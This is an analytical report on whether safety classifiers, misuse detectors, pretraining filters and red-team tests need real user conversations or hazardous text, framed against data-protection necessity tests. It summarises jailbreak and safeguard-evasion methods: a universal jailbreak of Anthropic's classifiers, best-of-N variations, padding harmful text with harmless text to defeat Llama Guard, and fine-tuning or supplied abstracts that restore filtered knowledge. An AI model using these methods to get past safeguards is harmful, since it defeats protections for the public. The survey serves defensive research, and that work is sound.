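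A developer can produce harmful text without a large laboratory. Chu and colleagues used a small, freely available model without safeguards to write 2,500 answers to harmful questions, and OpenAI's tool flagged 1,357 of them. The answers covered subjects such as hatred, violence and self-harm. They do not show that the model could write working instructions for a nerve agent.

Publishing a training set also carries risks. Nvidia released much of its data so that others could study and improve moderation, but Singh and colleagues warn that the same examples could help people find a classifier's limits, design jailbreaks or train a harmful model. Anthropic withheld some details of its method for security reasons. A company that replaces collected weapons documents with generated ones should therefore keep its existing access controls, at least until an expert has checked what the new documents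 reveal.

### Does this make real data unnecessary?

Anthropic's results show that a company can build a useful classifier for weapons requests without training on its customers' conversations. They do not show that real conversations would add nothing, since testing that would require comparing it with a second classifier trained on real conversations. But the burden of proof falls on the developer, so the lack of such a comparison counts against using customers' conversations.

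Invented examples still depend on real data. The model that generates them could not write a convincing question about nerve agents, or imitate a worried student, without having learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it personal or hazardous. This matters less to the legal question, which is whether the developer needs a further set of personal data. A company that already has the model can generate more examples without collecting anything new about its users. Whether developers can keep hazardous knowledge out of models is a separate question.

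Testing is a bigger problem, because when the same methods produce both the training examples and the test, the test can miss the same things as the training. In Anthropic's automated test, no single disguise got all ten questions answered, which the team took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. Members of the public found a universal jailbreak within a week. The classifier for answers also did better on supposedly new attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that the disguises were new only to the classifier for requests, so the answers may have been familiar.

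A small change in form can also defeat a classifier that looks perfect. Chu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, Meta's open classifier, to screen inputs to the chat model Qwen3. None of the harmful passages led to a harmful answer on their own, but 79% did when surrounded by longer harmless text. Splitting the text into smaller pieces before checking it reduced this to 3%. The developer could have found this weakness with invented text, but only if it had thought to test long documents.

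Attacks written by people who have agreed to try to break the system, as Anthropic's volunteers did, are probably the best substitute for customers' data on attacks. For false alarms, developers need data that resembles ordinary use, and an overall average is not enough. A classifier that refuses well below 1% of all conversations can still hinder a chemistry student if it blocks a quarter of graduate-level questions.

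A method that works for weapons may not work for every harm. Real requests for nerve agents are presumably so rare that a company could search millions of chats and find too few to train on, so invented examples may be the better source as well as the more private one. Scams and suicidal messages are much more common, and they are worded in ways that a written rule may not cover.

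## Do misuse detectors need real users' conversations?

Using personal data is easiest to defend for a misuse detector, because its designers know least about what kinds of input to expect. A refusal classifier can apply a rule written in advance, such as a ban on explaining how to purify a nerve agent, but a misuse detector has to find people who hide what they are doing and change their methods when a company bans them. Misuse is also rare, so the detector has to distinguish it from a large volume of ordinary conversation. Some misuse, such as a scam that uses several accounts, is detectable only by comparing many messages.

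These difficulties support different uses of data. The rarity of misuse is a reason to test detectors on ordinary chats, since a detector that raises too many false alarms is useless. Changes in how people misuse models are a reason to refresh the examples a detector learns from, and patterns of misuse across accounts are a reason to store messages for a while. None of this by itself shows that a company must train on its customers' conversations.

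### Early tests on real chats

Some of the first good evidence came from users' messages to Vicuna, a free chatbot that university researchers put online in 2023. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 of these messages and found that about 7% were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, caught 2.7%. Existing tools had mostly been trained on social media posts, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a request for something hateful can look friendly.

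The team then trained copies of one small language model on different data and tested them all on ToxicChat messages. A copy trained on six older datasets combined had an F1 score of 42.7 out of 100, while a copy trained on other ToxicChat messages scored 72.1. The difference was larger for jailbreaks, with the copy trained on older data catching 5% of them and the copy trained on ToxicChat catching 84%.

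This is close to the comparison a regulator would want, but the older datasets were weak alternatives. One consisted of film reviews, and none was a set of invented chatbot requests. The copy that scored best also had an easier task because it learned from messages sent to the same website in the same two weeks as the test messages. HaloGuard, trained mostly on generated data, later beat its rivals on ToxicChat, though some of that data imitated ToxicChat messages.

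Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations from the Vicuna site and a related one. They trained a moderation model on about 1,000 flagged messages from these conversations in each of five categories, such as violence and self-harm, along with ordinary messages. Training raised the model's F1 from 0.35 to 0.65 out of 1. GPT-4, a more capable model, scored 0.71 without those messages, using only written definitions of the categories. The test had just 110 messages, too few to tell with confidence which model did better.

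### From invented chats to real ones

More recently, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, measured how a detector that does well on invented chats performs on real ones. The detector calculates how a chatbot's parameters would have to change for the chatbot to start its answer with "Sure", and compares that change with the one that known harmful requests produce.

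The detector had to separate 537 attacks written by people from harmless conversations. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless chat, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 against 183 harmless chats written by a model, but 0.76 against 2,000 real ones from *WildChat*, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by giving free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their conversations. A threshold that falsely flagged 8.7% of the model-written chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones, so a company that relied on the model-written chats would have missed the problem before release.

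Much of this gap may exist because the invented chats were too easy. They were short, polished and about subjects such as cooking and travel, while the team chose WildChat conversations about as long as the attacks. Generating long, angry or confused chats might have given a better warning of the failure. The detector was not trained on either set of harmless chats, so the failure concerned the choice of threshold.

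*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on invented conversations but 0.695 when the attacks came from human testers, while Qwen3Guard held at 0.997. The paper's detector was trained on conversations built from templates. At first it picked up quirks of the templates and raised false alarms on real chats from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. Its developers then penalised it for learning features that revealed which type of attack a conversation came from, and the false alarms on those chats fell to zero. So a change in the training method fixed a problem that might have seemed to require real data.

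The detector did worse on unfamiliar attacks. When the developers trained it on four types of attack and tested it on a fifth, it averaged 0.647, not far above guessing. When they trained it on only two types, it did worse than guessing. Nobody can write examples of an attack method they have not thought of. A company's old conversations will not contain a new method either, but its current ones may.

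Any set of examples can also go out of date. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to label records of AI models handling requests as safe or unsafe. A trained classifier scored 0.834 on data like its training data and 0.448 on the final test, where the data differed. The team reached 0.66 by combining a general-purpose model's judgements with a search for signs that the AI had refused. This is little evidence about customers' chats in particular, but it is another sign that a capable general model can handle changes in the data better than a small one trained on older examples.

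A company may not notice such a decline. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal, because labels for live messages rarely arrive in real time. The paper proposes monitoring the classifier's outputs for statistical changes. This could show a company when it needs a fresh sample of conversations, so staff would not have to read chats continuously.

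None of these studies trained one detector on invented chats and an identical one on a company's real chats. They support testing on real conversations much more strongly than training on them.

### What companies do with flagged conversations

Claude's users can stop Anthropic from training on their chats, but Anthropic may still use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. This exception applies even after a user has turned training off, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Wheeler (2025) noted the same exception in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, when Anthropic started using consumer chats for training unless users objected.

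OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that new conversations do not train the company's models once a user has opted out. It states no exception for flagged chats, but it does not explain whether "our models" includes its safety classifiers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) is similarly unclear. Google does not train its AI models on new chats from people who have turned off Keep Activity, unless they send feedback. But the notice lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as a legitimate interest, without explaining whether this covers those people's chats.

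The table compares the rules for personal accounts. The storage and access rules for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can flagged chats train safety models after an opt-out? | Yes | No exception stated | Unclear |
| How long does the company keep chats? | Flagged chats up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7; other chats up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Temporary chats up to 30 days for safety; deleted chats up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to 3 years after human review |
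| Who can read them? | A few training staff, for chats that users share to improve Claude; flagged chats can go to safety review | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse investigations, support and legal matters, and for improving models unless the user opted out | Trained reviewers, including contractors, even with Keep Activity off |

OpenAI also logs every time someone reads a user's content.

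Anthropic's exception makes sense for a scammer, who would otherwise opt out. It is harder to defend for everyone else whose chat is flagged. In the earlier example of a detector for suicidal messages, more than 95% of the warnings were wrong. If a misuse detector's warnings were wrong as often, a company that trained on every flagged conversation would be using mostly innocent ones, some from people who had opted out. These false alarms are useful because they show the detector what to ignore, but a reviewer could often replace one with an invented message that serves the same purpose.

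Flagged chats also leave out whatever the old detector missed, so a new detector trained only on them would mostly learn to catch what the old one already caught. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had let through, and built their test around them. A company can look for missed cases by studying victims' reports, checking the earlier activity of accounts it has banned, or reading a small random sample of unflagged chats. Random sampling intrudes on people nobody suspects, so it makes sense to try the other sources first. However, only a random sample can reveal misuse that no one has reported.

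### The dispute over 30 days of storage

Business customers have had more success in limiting what AI companies keep. Some had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company discards their prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for its most capable models. Its reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a request until one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic would therefore keep all prompts and answers for these models for 30 days. Its staff could read a conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log would record each access.

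In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a less intrusive design. Automated systems compare related conversations. The customer either keeps the text on its own infrastructure or has OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem, but its staff cannot read the conversation. Images that may be CSAM are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases.

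About two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, in which customers can store the data themselves and receive the warnings directly. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models under the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* still says that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed the 30-day rule as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers until the new system is ready.

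This is roughly how a necessity test should work, except that the pressure came from large customers rather than a judge. Anthropic had a good argument for comparing messages over time, but a weaker one for holding the messages itself. Within three months, two companies had designed systems that did not require Anthropic to hold them.

The new designs may be less effective. If warnings go to the customer, they also reach any manager there who is behind the misuse. OpenAI at least receives a signal it can act on, and in *Your data* it reserves the right to keep and read particular customers' flagged content when it needs to investigate severe risks. Neither company's announcement gives detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the private versions catch as much misuse.

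Someone with a free chatbot account has no cloud storage to put the data in. But OpenAI also has a version for businesses in which it stores encrypted logs itself and doesn't let human reviewers see them unless the law requires it. A regulator could reasonably ask why ordinary users don't get the same protection.

### Self-harm and emotional crisis

Messages about self-harm are rare and very personal. Of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 863 triggered the self-harm label in OpenAI's moderation tool, and the tool probably missed others. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a company would have to draw two million messages at random to find about 1,000 such messages.

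People in crisis are not trying to evade the detector and have usually done nothing wrong, so there is much less reason to override their choice to opt out of training. Their messages are also health data, which a company cannot use just because its purpose is good. But someone could die if the detector misses a message, and invented messages may leave out the signs that matter. For example, a user might mention giving away a beloved dog while chatting about moving house, a detail that someone writing test messages from a list of warning signs might never think to include.

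One compromise is to generate conversations modeled on a few real ones. *YouthSafe* (2025), a paper on risks to young people who use chatbots, gave a model a child's profile, a type of risk, a scenario and some real conversations, and asked it for a realistic exchange of about five turns. A crisis team could do the same with conversations from people who have recovered and agreed to help. Clinicians would need to check the results, because a model may copy identifying details from an example or make every user sound alike. The team would also need to test the detector on some real conversations that the generator had never seen, to find out whether it works on more than generated ones.

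### What the alternatives lose

WildChat shows that people will donate their conversations in return for a free service. The Vicuna site, which collected LMSYS conversations, relied on its terms of use, which would probably not count as valid consent under the GDPR. Donated conversations can include bad behavior, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the LMSYS conversations, mostly for sexual content, but careful scammers have no reason to donate theirs.

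The quality of donated data can also fall. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, discarded WildChat data from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in activity that did not look like conversation. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so researchers cannot reliably follow one person from chat to chat, which a misuse detector often needs to do.

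Contractors who write conversations for a company know that it will use their work, and they can produce attacks that a template would not. Llama Guard 3 scored much lower against human testers, which suggests that human attackers can make a big difference. But contractors work to a brief and a deadline, so they can't easily imitate a scammer who may spend weeks winning someone's trust. They are even less able to reproduce the variety of ordinary use, which a company needs to measure false alarms.

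**Pseudonymised extracts** keep people's actual words. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic removes the user's ID before staff review chats that people have shared for training. But the text can still identify someone. Lin and colleagues removed the personal details they could find by hand, and labelled the messages themselves instead of hiring online workers. That is feasible for 10,000 messages but not for ten million. Shorter extracts reveal less about a person but also remove the context that makes a scam recognisable.

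Anthropic's Clio lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading their chats. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a model first describes each conversation without personal details, for example by stating what the user asked for. Clio groups similar descriptions, drops groups with too few chats or users (for instance, fewer than 50 chats), and summarises the rest. Another model then grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5.

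A safety team could learn from such a summary that people are asking for help with a new kind of scam, and could then invent examples of it. But a detector could not learn from the summary how scammers phrase their requests. The minimum group size protects privacy, but if only 20 chats involve a new method, it also hides those chats from the safety team.

Summaries are not completely private either. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) warns that identifying details could survive if several safeguards fail together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone. *CLIOPATRA* examines ways to extract private information from these summaries.

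**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one person's data. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and that M is a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding someone's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. With ε = 1, it can nearly triple that probability.

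A company that wants to publish how many users asked about a certain scam can meet this condition by adding random noise to the number. At ε = 0.1, the standard method changes the count by about 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 5 meaningless. To train a model under the same condition, a developer limits how much each person's messages can change the parameters and adds noise at every training step. Accuracy again falls most for rare cases, because the guarantee stops the model from depending heavily on a few people, and a new kind of misuse may come from only a few people.

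Differential privacy reduces what the finished detector can reveal about the conversations used to train it, and could help to show that the detector is anonymous. The developer still has to justify using the original conversations in training.

### Training, testing and live monitoring

The evidence does not yet show that companies need their customers' ordinary conversations to train misuse detectors. A developer should first try a capable general model with a written policy, and then add examples generated by models and written by contractors. If the detector still misses too much, confirmed cases of abuse are the easiest real data to justify, because they contain what the other sources lack and come from relatively few accounts. Private chats from people who have opted out are the hardest to justify, especially when the only reason for suspicion is an alarm that no one has reviewed.

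Testing differs from training because invented chats can give a badly wrong false-alarm rate, as they did for Sheta and colleagues. In their case, 100 real conversations would have been enough to expose the mistake. Measuring smaller errors takes more conversations, but a test set can still be far smaller than a training set, and the company can delete it afterwards, as the Digi ruling on test databases requires. A random sample works well for measuring false alarms but badly for measuring misses when the harm is as rare as suicidal intent, so a crisis team would do better to measure misses on conversations from volunteers.

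Live monitoring requires real conversations, because they are what the detector checks. But a company can limit how long it keeps them and who reads them. If the detector checks each message separately, the company can discard each one immediately afterward. Comparing messages over days or weeks requires storage, but encrypted storage may be enough, with no human access until an automated system flags messages for review. A company that wants to keep readable copies of everyone's chats should have to show which kinds of misuse it would otherwise miss.

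## Must a model learn from harmful text in order to refuse it?

Refusal classifiers and misuse detectors work alongside a language model, but the model itself also learns to decline harmful requests. In pretraining, it first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer then uses a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and teach it what to refuse. Some researchers argue that post-training works well only if the pretraining text included toxic or dangerous material.

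If they are right, developers have a reason to keep both sensitive text, such as abusive forum posts, and hazardous text, such as technical papers about pathogens.

### The evidence for keeping toxic text

In an early test, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of two public collections, C4 (web pages) and the Pile (which also includes books, code and research papers). To filter them, they scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with the moderation tool Perspective and removed everything above a chosen threshold. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on labelled examples of offensive language and tested how well it recognised offensive language in new examples.

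The strictest filter removed 39% of C4. The resulting model scored 52% lower for producing toxic text, but was 5.2% worse at recognising it. On the Pile, the same threshold made recognition 2.7% worse. When the team instead removed the least toxic 8% of C4, recognition improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 15.6%. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for what the filtered models missed in pretraining.

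Most of the loss came from difficult cases. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the strictly filtered C4 model scored 90.2, compared with 91.1 for the unfiltered one. On the last round of DynaHate, which contains hate speech chosen to fool classifiers, the filtered model scored 75.6 and the unfiltered one 84.2. The filtered models also had less text to learn from and did slightly worse at answering ordinary questions. But having less text cannot fully explain the loss, because a different filter, which removed more than half of C4 for poor writing, improved the recognition of toxic text.

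In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of clean text, roughly 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4. They then added enough 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total training data.

Their explanation for why this might help is geometric. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

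E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

A direction's entanglement is 0 when it is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. When a model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the direction for something harmless, so suppressing one damages the other. Li and colleagues tested this on a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, so at least two of the patterns' directions had to overlap by 0.43 or more. As a rare pattern became more common in the training data, its entanglement fell.

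In the larger model, adding 4chan posts made the output more toxic at first but easier to correct. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
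| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. Weak steering hardly affected the general ability of the model trained on 10% 4chan text to predict text, but strong steering reduced that ability more than it did in the clean model. Steering worked less well on models trained on more than 10% 4chan text.

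The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 10% model. The difference is 15 requests, which could be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of requests with either model.

C4 is also unusually clean and 4chan unusually abusive, so the experiment provides little evidence about an ordinary web collection that already contains some abuse. Li and colleagues did not test whether invented insults would have helped as much as real ones.

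### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful text instead of keeping it unchanged or removing it. They scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5, and had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 with explanations and context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

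They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material. After post-training that included refusals, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded and the models' average scores on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks | General ability |
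|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Deleting the harmful text made refusals less durable, as supporters of the claim would predict, but training on the rewritten text worked better than training on the originals. A model may need to learn about racism or fraud without needing the words of racists or fraudsters. The last model did have some losses that aren't visible in its average score. It solved 4.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with 7.0% for the model trained on unfiltered text, and did slightly worse on trivia.

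The best version, which cut the share of successful attacks to 8.4%, was pretrained on harmful passages with a special warning tag inserted. When the finished model wrote an answer, the system dropped the continuations most likely to lead to that tag. This suggests that labelled originals can still help, although part of the gain may come from the change in how the system chose its words.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also supports adding useful text over relying on harmful text. It reports that adding synthetic documents to pretraining improved models' alignment, or how well they behave as their developers intend, with a marginal effect on general ability. The method did not obviously require filtering the rest of the data.

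### Removing text about biological weapons

The results look very different for technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to retain some flagged documents in the final stage.

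On the harder part of a multiple-choice test about dangerous biology, the unfiltered model got 43.2% right and the strongly filtered model got 34.7%. Guessing would give 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other choices, the filtered ones did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of unrelated abilities. The model with the weaker filter scored 44.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did slightly better than the unfiltered model on three tests of language and common sense.

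The filtered models were also hard to retrain. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, they still had less biology knowledge than the unfiltered model. By comparison, even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The same fine-tuning did not restore the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models.

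The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and they did well when a question came with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the paper could also read it without the model, but this is less reassuring if the person needs a model to explain it.

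Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues reduced a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8% by filtering out weapons-related text. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin above chance. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, prose or code. Mathematics results varied with the filtering threshold but showed no significant loss at the one they chose. They did not test whether fine-tuning or information in a prompt would restore the missing ability.

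Both teams had to identify the dangerous text before they could remove it. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from 24,453 documents on related biology. The list caught nearly everything it was meant to, but roughly half of the documents it flagged in tests were harmless. It included words such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", so a model trained on the filtered data may miss ordinary biology that the general tests barely cover. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on invented documents. The classifier that did best on these did not improve the real filter, perhaps because real web pages differed from the invented documents.

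### Recognising a danger and being able to cause it

The results for toxic and technical text need not conflict, because the models were learning different things. To refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, a model has to recognise the request and know that nerve agents are deadly weapons. That fact appears in news reports and encyclopaedias. Making one requires knowing the right chemicals, temperatures and order of steps, which appear in far fewer documents. A developer can remove many of those documents and keep the news reports.

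For insults, the ability to recognise harmful text is much closer to the ability to write it. A model that can identify which words degrade a group of people already has most of what it takes to write the insult. Removing abusive text therefore takes away examples the model could have used to recognise abuse, and the model may still be able to piece together something offensive from ordinary language.

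O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between knowledge, which consists of precise facts from relatively few documents, and propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to attempt harmful requests. To test it, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and was easier to manipulate with a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers. The models were small, so the result supports the explanation but does not prove it.

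*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review from August 2026, finds the same pattern across several studies. Filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out toxicity does not. It also reports that removing narrower scientific topics has not worked as well. A developer may therefore have to remove a lot of harmless science to be confident that the dangerous part is gone.

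None of this yet shows that a model with less dangerous knowledge can learn to refuse properly. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their main models as chatbots, so their experiment measured only what the models knew. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested refusal training on models whose data had been filtered by individual tokens instead of whole documents. These models applied the training to new cases better than an unfiltered model did, the opposite of what the claim predicts for this kind of knowledge. The filtering also worked better on larger models.

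A model can also recognize harmful text without refusing it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on models that write code, cites evidence that a model can keep its internal information about harmfulness after harmful fine-tuning weakens its refusals. More toxic text in pretraining might improve that information without making the model act on it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean one until the team corrected it.

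The hardest case for filtering is a dangerous request that does not look dangerous. Someone might ask about one chemical reaction without naming the weapon it leads to, and a model that has never learned the recipe may not recognise the reaction as a step in it. This matters less if the model also doesn't know the answer, but a model with a search tool could find the answer and explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, gives such tools as a reason not to rely on training data alone.

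O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for models that anyone can download and modify, and that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable. A company that runs its own model can add a separate classifier, which may be trained on more chemistry than the model it protects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could also keep dangerous papers in a database that the model can access only for approved users.

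### Which parts would pass a necessity test?

The claim that a model must train on weapons instructions to refuse them would fail a necessity test, because the experiments show that leaving them out causes little loss of general ability and no loss of refusal. The models tested were much smaller than today's best, so a developer of a very large model could argue that the results do not carry over. It would need evidence, though, and the finding that token filtering improves with scale is evidence against this argument. Data protection law would seldom raise the question, since most of this text names only its authors, but the same reasoning would apply under any rule that requires researchers to prefer safer material.

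O'Brien and colleagues used harmful examples in post-training for the circuit breaking that stopped models from exploiting an abstract supplied to them. A developer can defend using a few thousand controlled documents this way much more easily than leaving all such text in the pretraining data.

The argument for abusive posts is stronger, because they helped in two experiments and the difference on deliberately difficult hate speech was large. But the developer must also rule out rewritten posts, invented abuse and a separate classifier trained on generated examples as alternatives. Maini and colleagues' rewritten text preserved refusals better than unfiltered text did, and nobody has compared real and invented abuse in otherwise identical pretraining. Without that comparison, a developer has not proved that it needs the real posts.

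Rewriting does not avoid the legal problem entirely. Someone still has to collect the original posts and give them to the model that rewrites them, which uses personal data. But the developer could remove names first and delete the originals afterwards, and the final model would never train on them.

If a comparison did favour real posts, it would justify using only a limited amount of them. Li and colleagues got their best steering results with 10%, and that figure comes from one small model. The developer should also remove usernames and the names of private individuals, since a model can presumably learn what a slur means without the name of the person it was aimed at. The developer's case would be stronger because the posts are public, as Meta's was in Cologne, but Article 9 would still protect a person whose religion someone else had revealed in an insult.

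Computer security is harder to judge than weapons or abuse, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. A model that has never seen malicious code may be poor at spotting it or repairing the weakness it exploits. The August 2026 review lists this as an open question. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* describes joint work on GRAM, a possible alternative to filtering that aims to control access to dangerous knowledge within a model. Anthropic has not tested GRAM on its largest models or applied it to any version of Claude, and warns that some dangerous skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. For those skills, a developer could reasonably argue that it needs the hazardous text, though mainly to make the model useful to defenders rather than to teach it to refuse.

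## Do red-team models and weapons-related tests need dangerous material?

Even if a developer keeps weapons instructions out of a model's training data, someone has to test whether the model would help a person build a weapon. Many useful tests don't require the tester to have the right answer already, though asking the model for instructions and checking whether they are correct seems to.

### What a red-team model learns from

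A red-team model can learn from a classifier's score alone, so it never needs to see a correct dangerous answer, but the classifier has to learn from examples. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), the red-team model and the target were both versions of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The team trained the classifier, a much smaller version, on conversations from an earlier project in which people had provoked chatbots into offensive replies. The method therefore relied on old human-written attacks to define a failure, though it needed no new ones. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, rebuilt the method with smaller, publicly available models and tried several targets and classifiers.

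Offensiveness is fairly easy to score because a classifier can recognise an insult without checking any facts. Answers about chemical weapons are harder to score because they can be detailed and confident but wrong. If the score doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, the red-team model may learn to elicit answers that are convincing but false.

### When the score needs a right answer

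How much dangerous material a test needs depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot refuses weapons questions only has to check for refusals. This is easy and safe, but it counts a useless answer as just as bad as a working recipe.

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers needed hazardous text because they graded each answer against an unrestricted model's answer. But the unrestricted model's answers do not have to be correct. If one gets a step wrong and the guarded model repeats the mistake, the safeguard has still failed to block the response.

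Whether an answer is correct matters when a test measures whether the model knows enough to be dangerous. Someone then has to check the chemistry or biology, but an expert can do this by reading the model's answers, without writing down a correct version to keep on record.

Testing also creates hazardous material, since every successful attack on a knowledgeable model produces a dangerous answer. A team that only wants a success rate can record whether each attack succeeded and delete the answer. Engineers who repair the safeguard will usually want to see what got past it, but a few examples under tight access controls may be enough.

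A developer could also practise on a harmless subject, for example by forbidding a chatbot to discuss baking bread, training a classifier to enforce the rule, and paying people to extract a recipe. This would test many tricks for disguising a request, and the developer could publish everything. The result might not carry over to weapons, because the line between permitted and forbidden topics is much harder to draw in chemistry than in baking. The exercise would still be a sensible first round before anyone handles real weapons questions.

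### Questions that stop short of the danger

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge. At the time, companies kept their own tests private, which left outside researchers with little material to work with. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The questions are proxies because they cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most dangerous details.

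The team also wanted to use the questions to develop unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model after training. They therefore concentrated on knowledge useful for attacks, because a method that also removed knowledge of laboratory safety would make the model worse for legitimate users.

People and models can often pick the right option on a multiple-choice test with little knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by using stricter tests in their filtering experiment. Publishing a test creates another problem, because its questions can end up in later models' training data. A low score after unlearning may mean only that the knowledge no longer shows in the model's answers, and that fine-tuning could bring it back.

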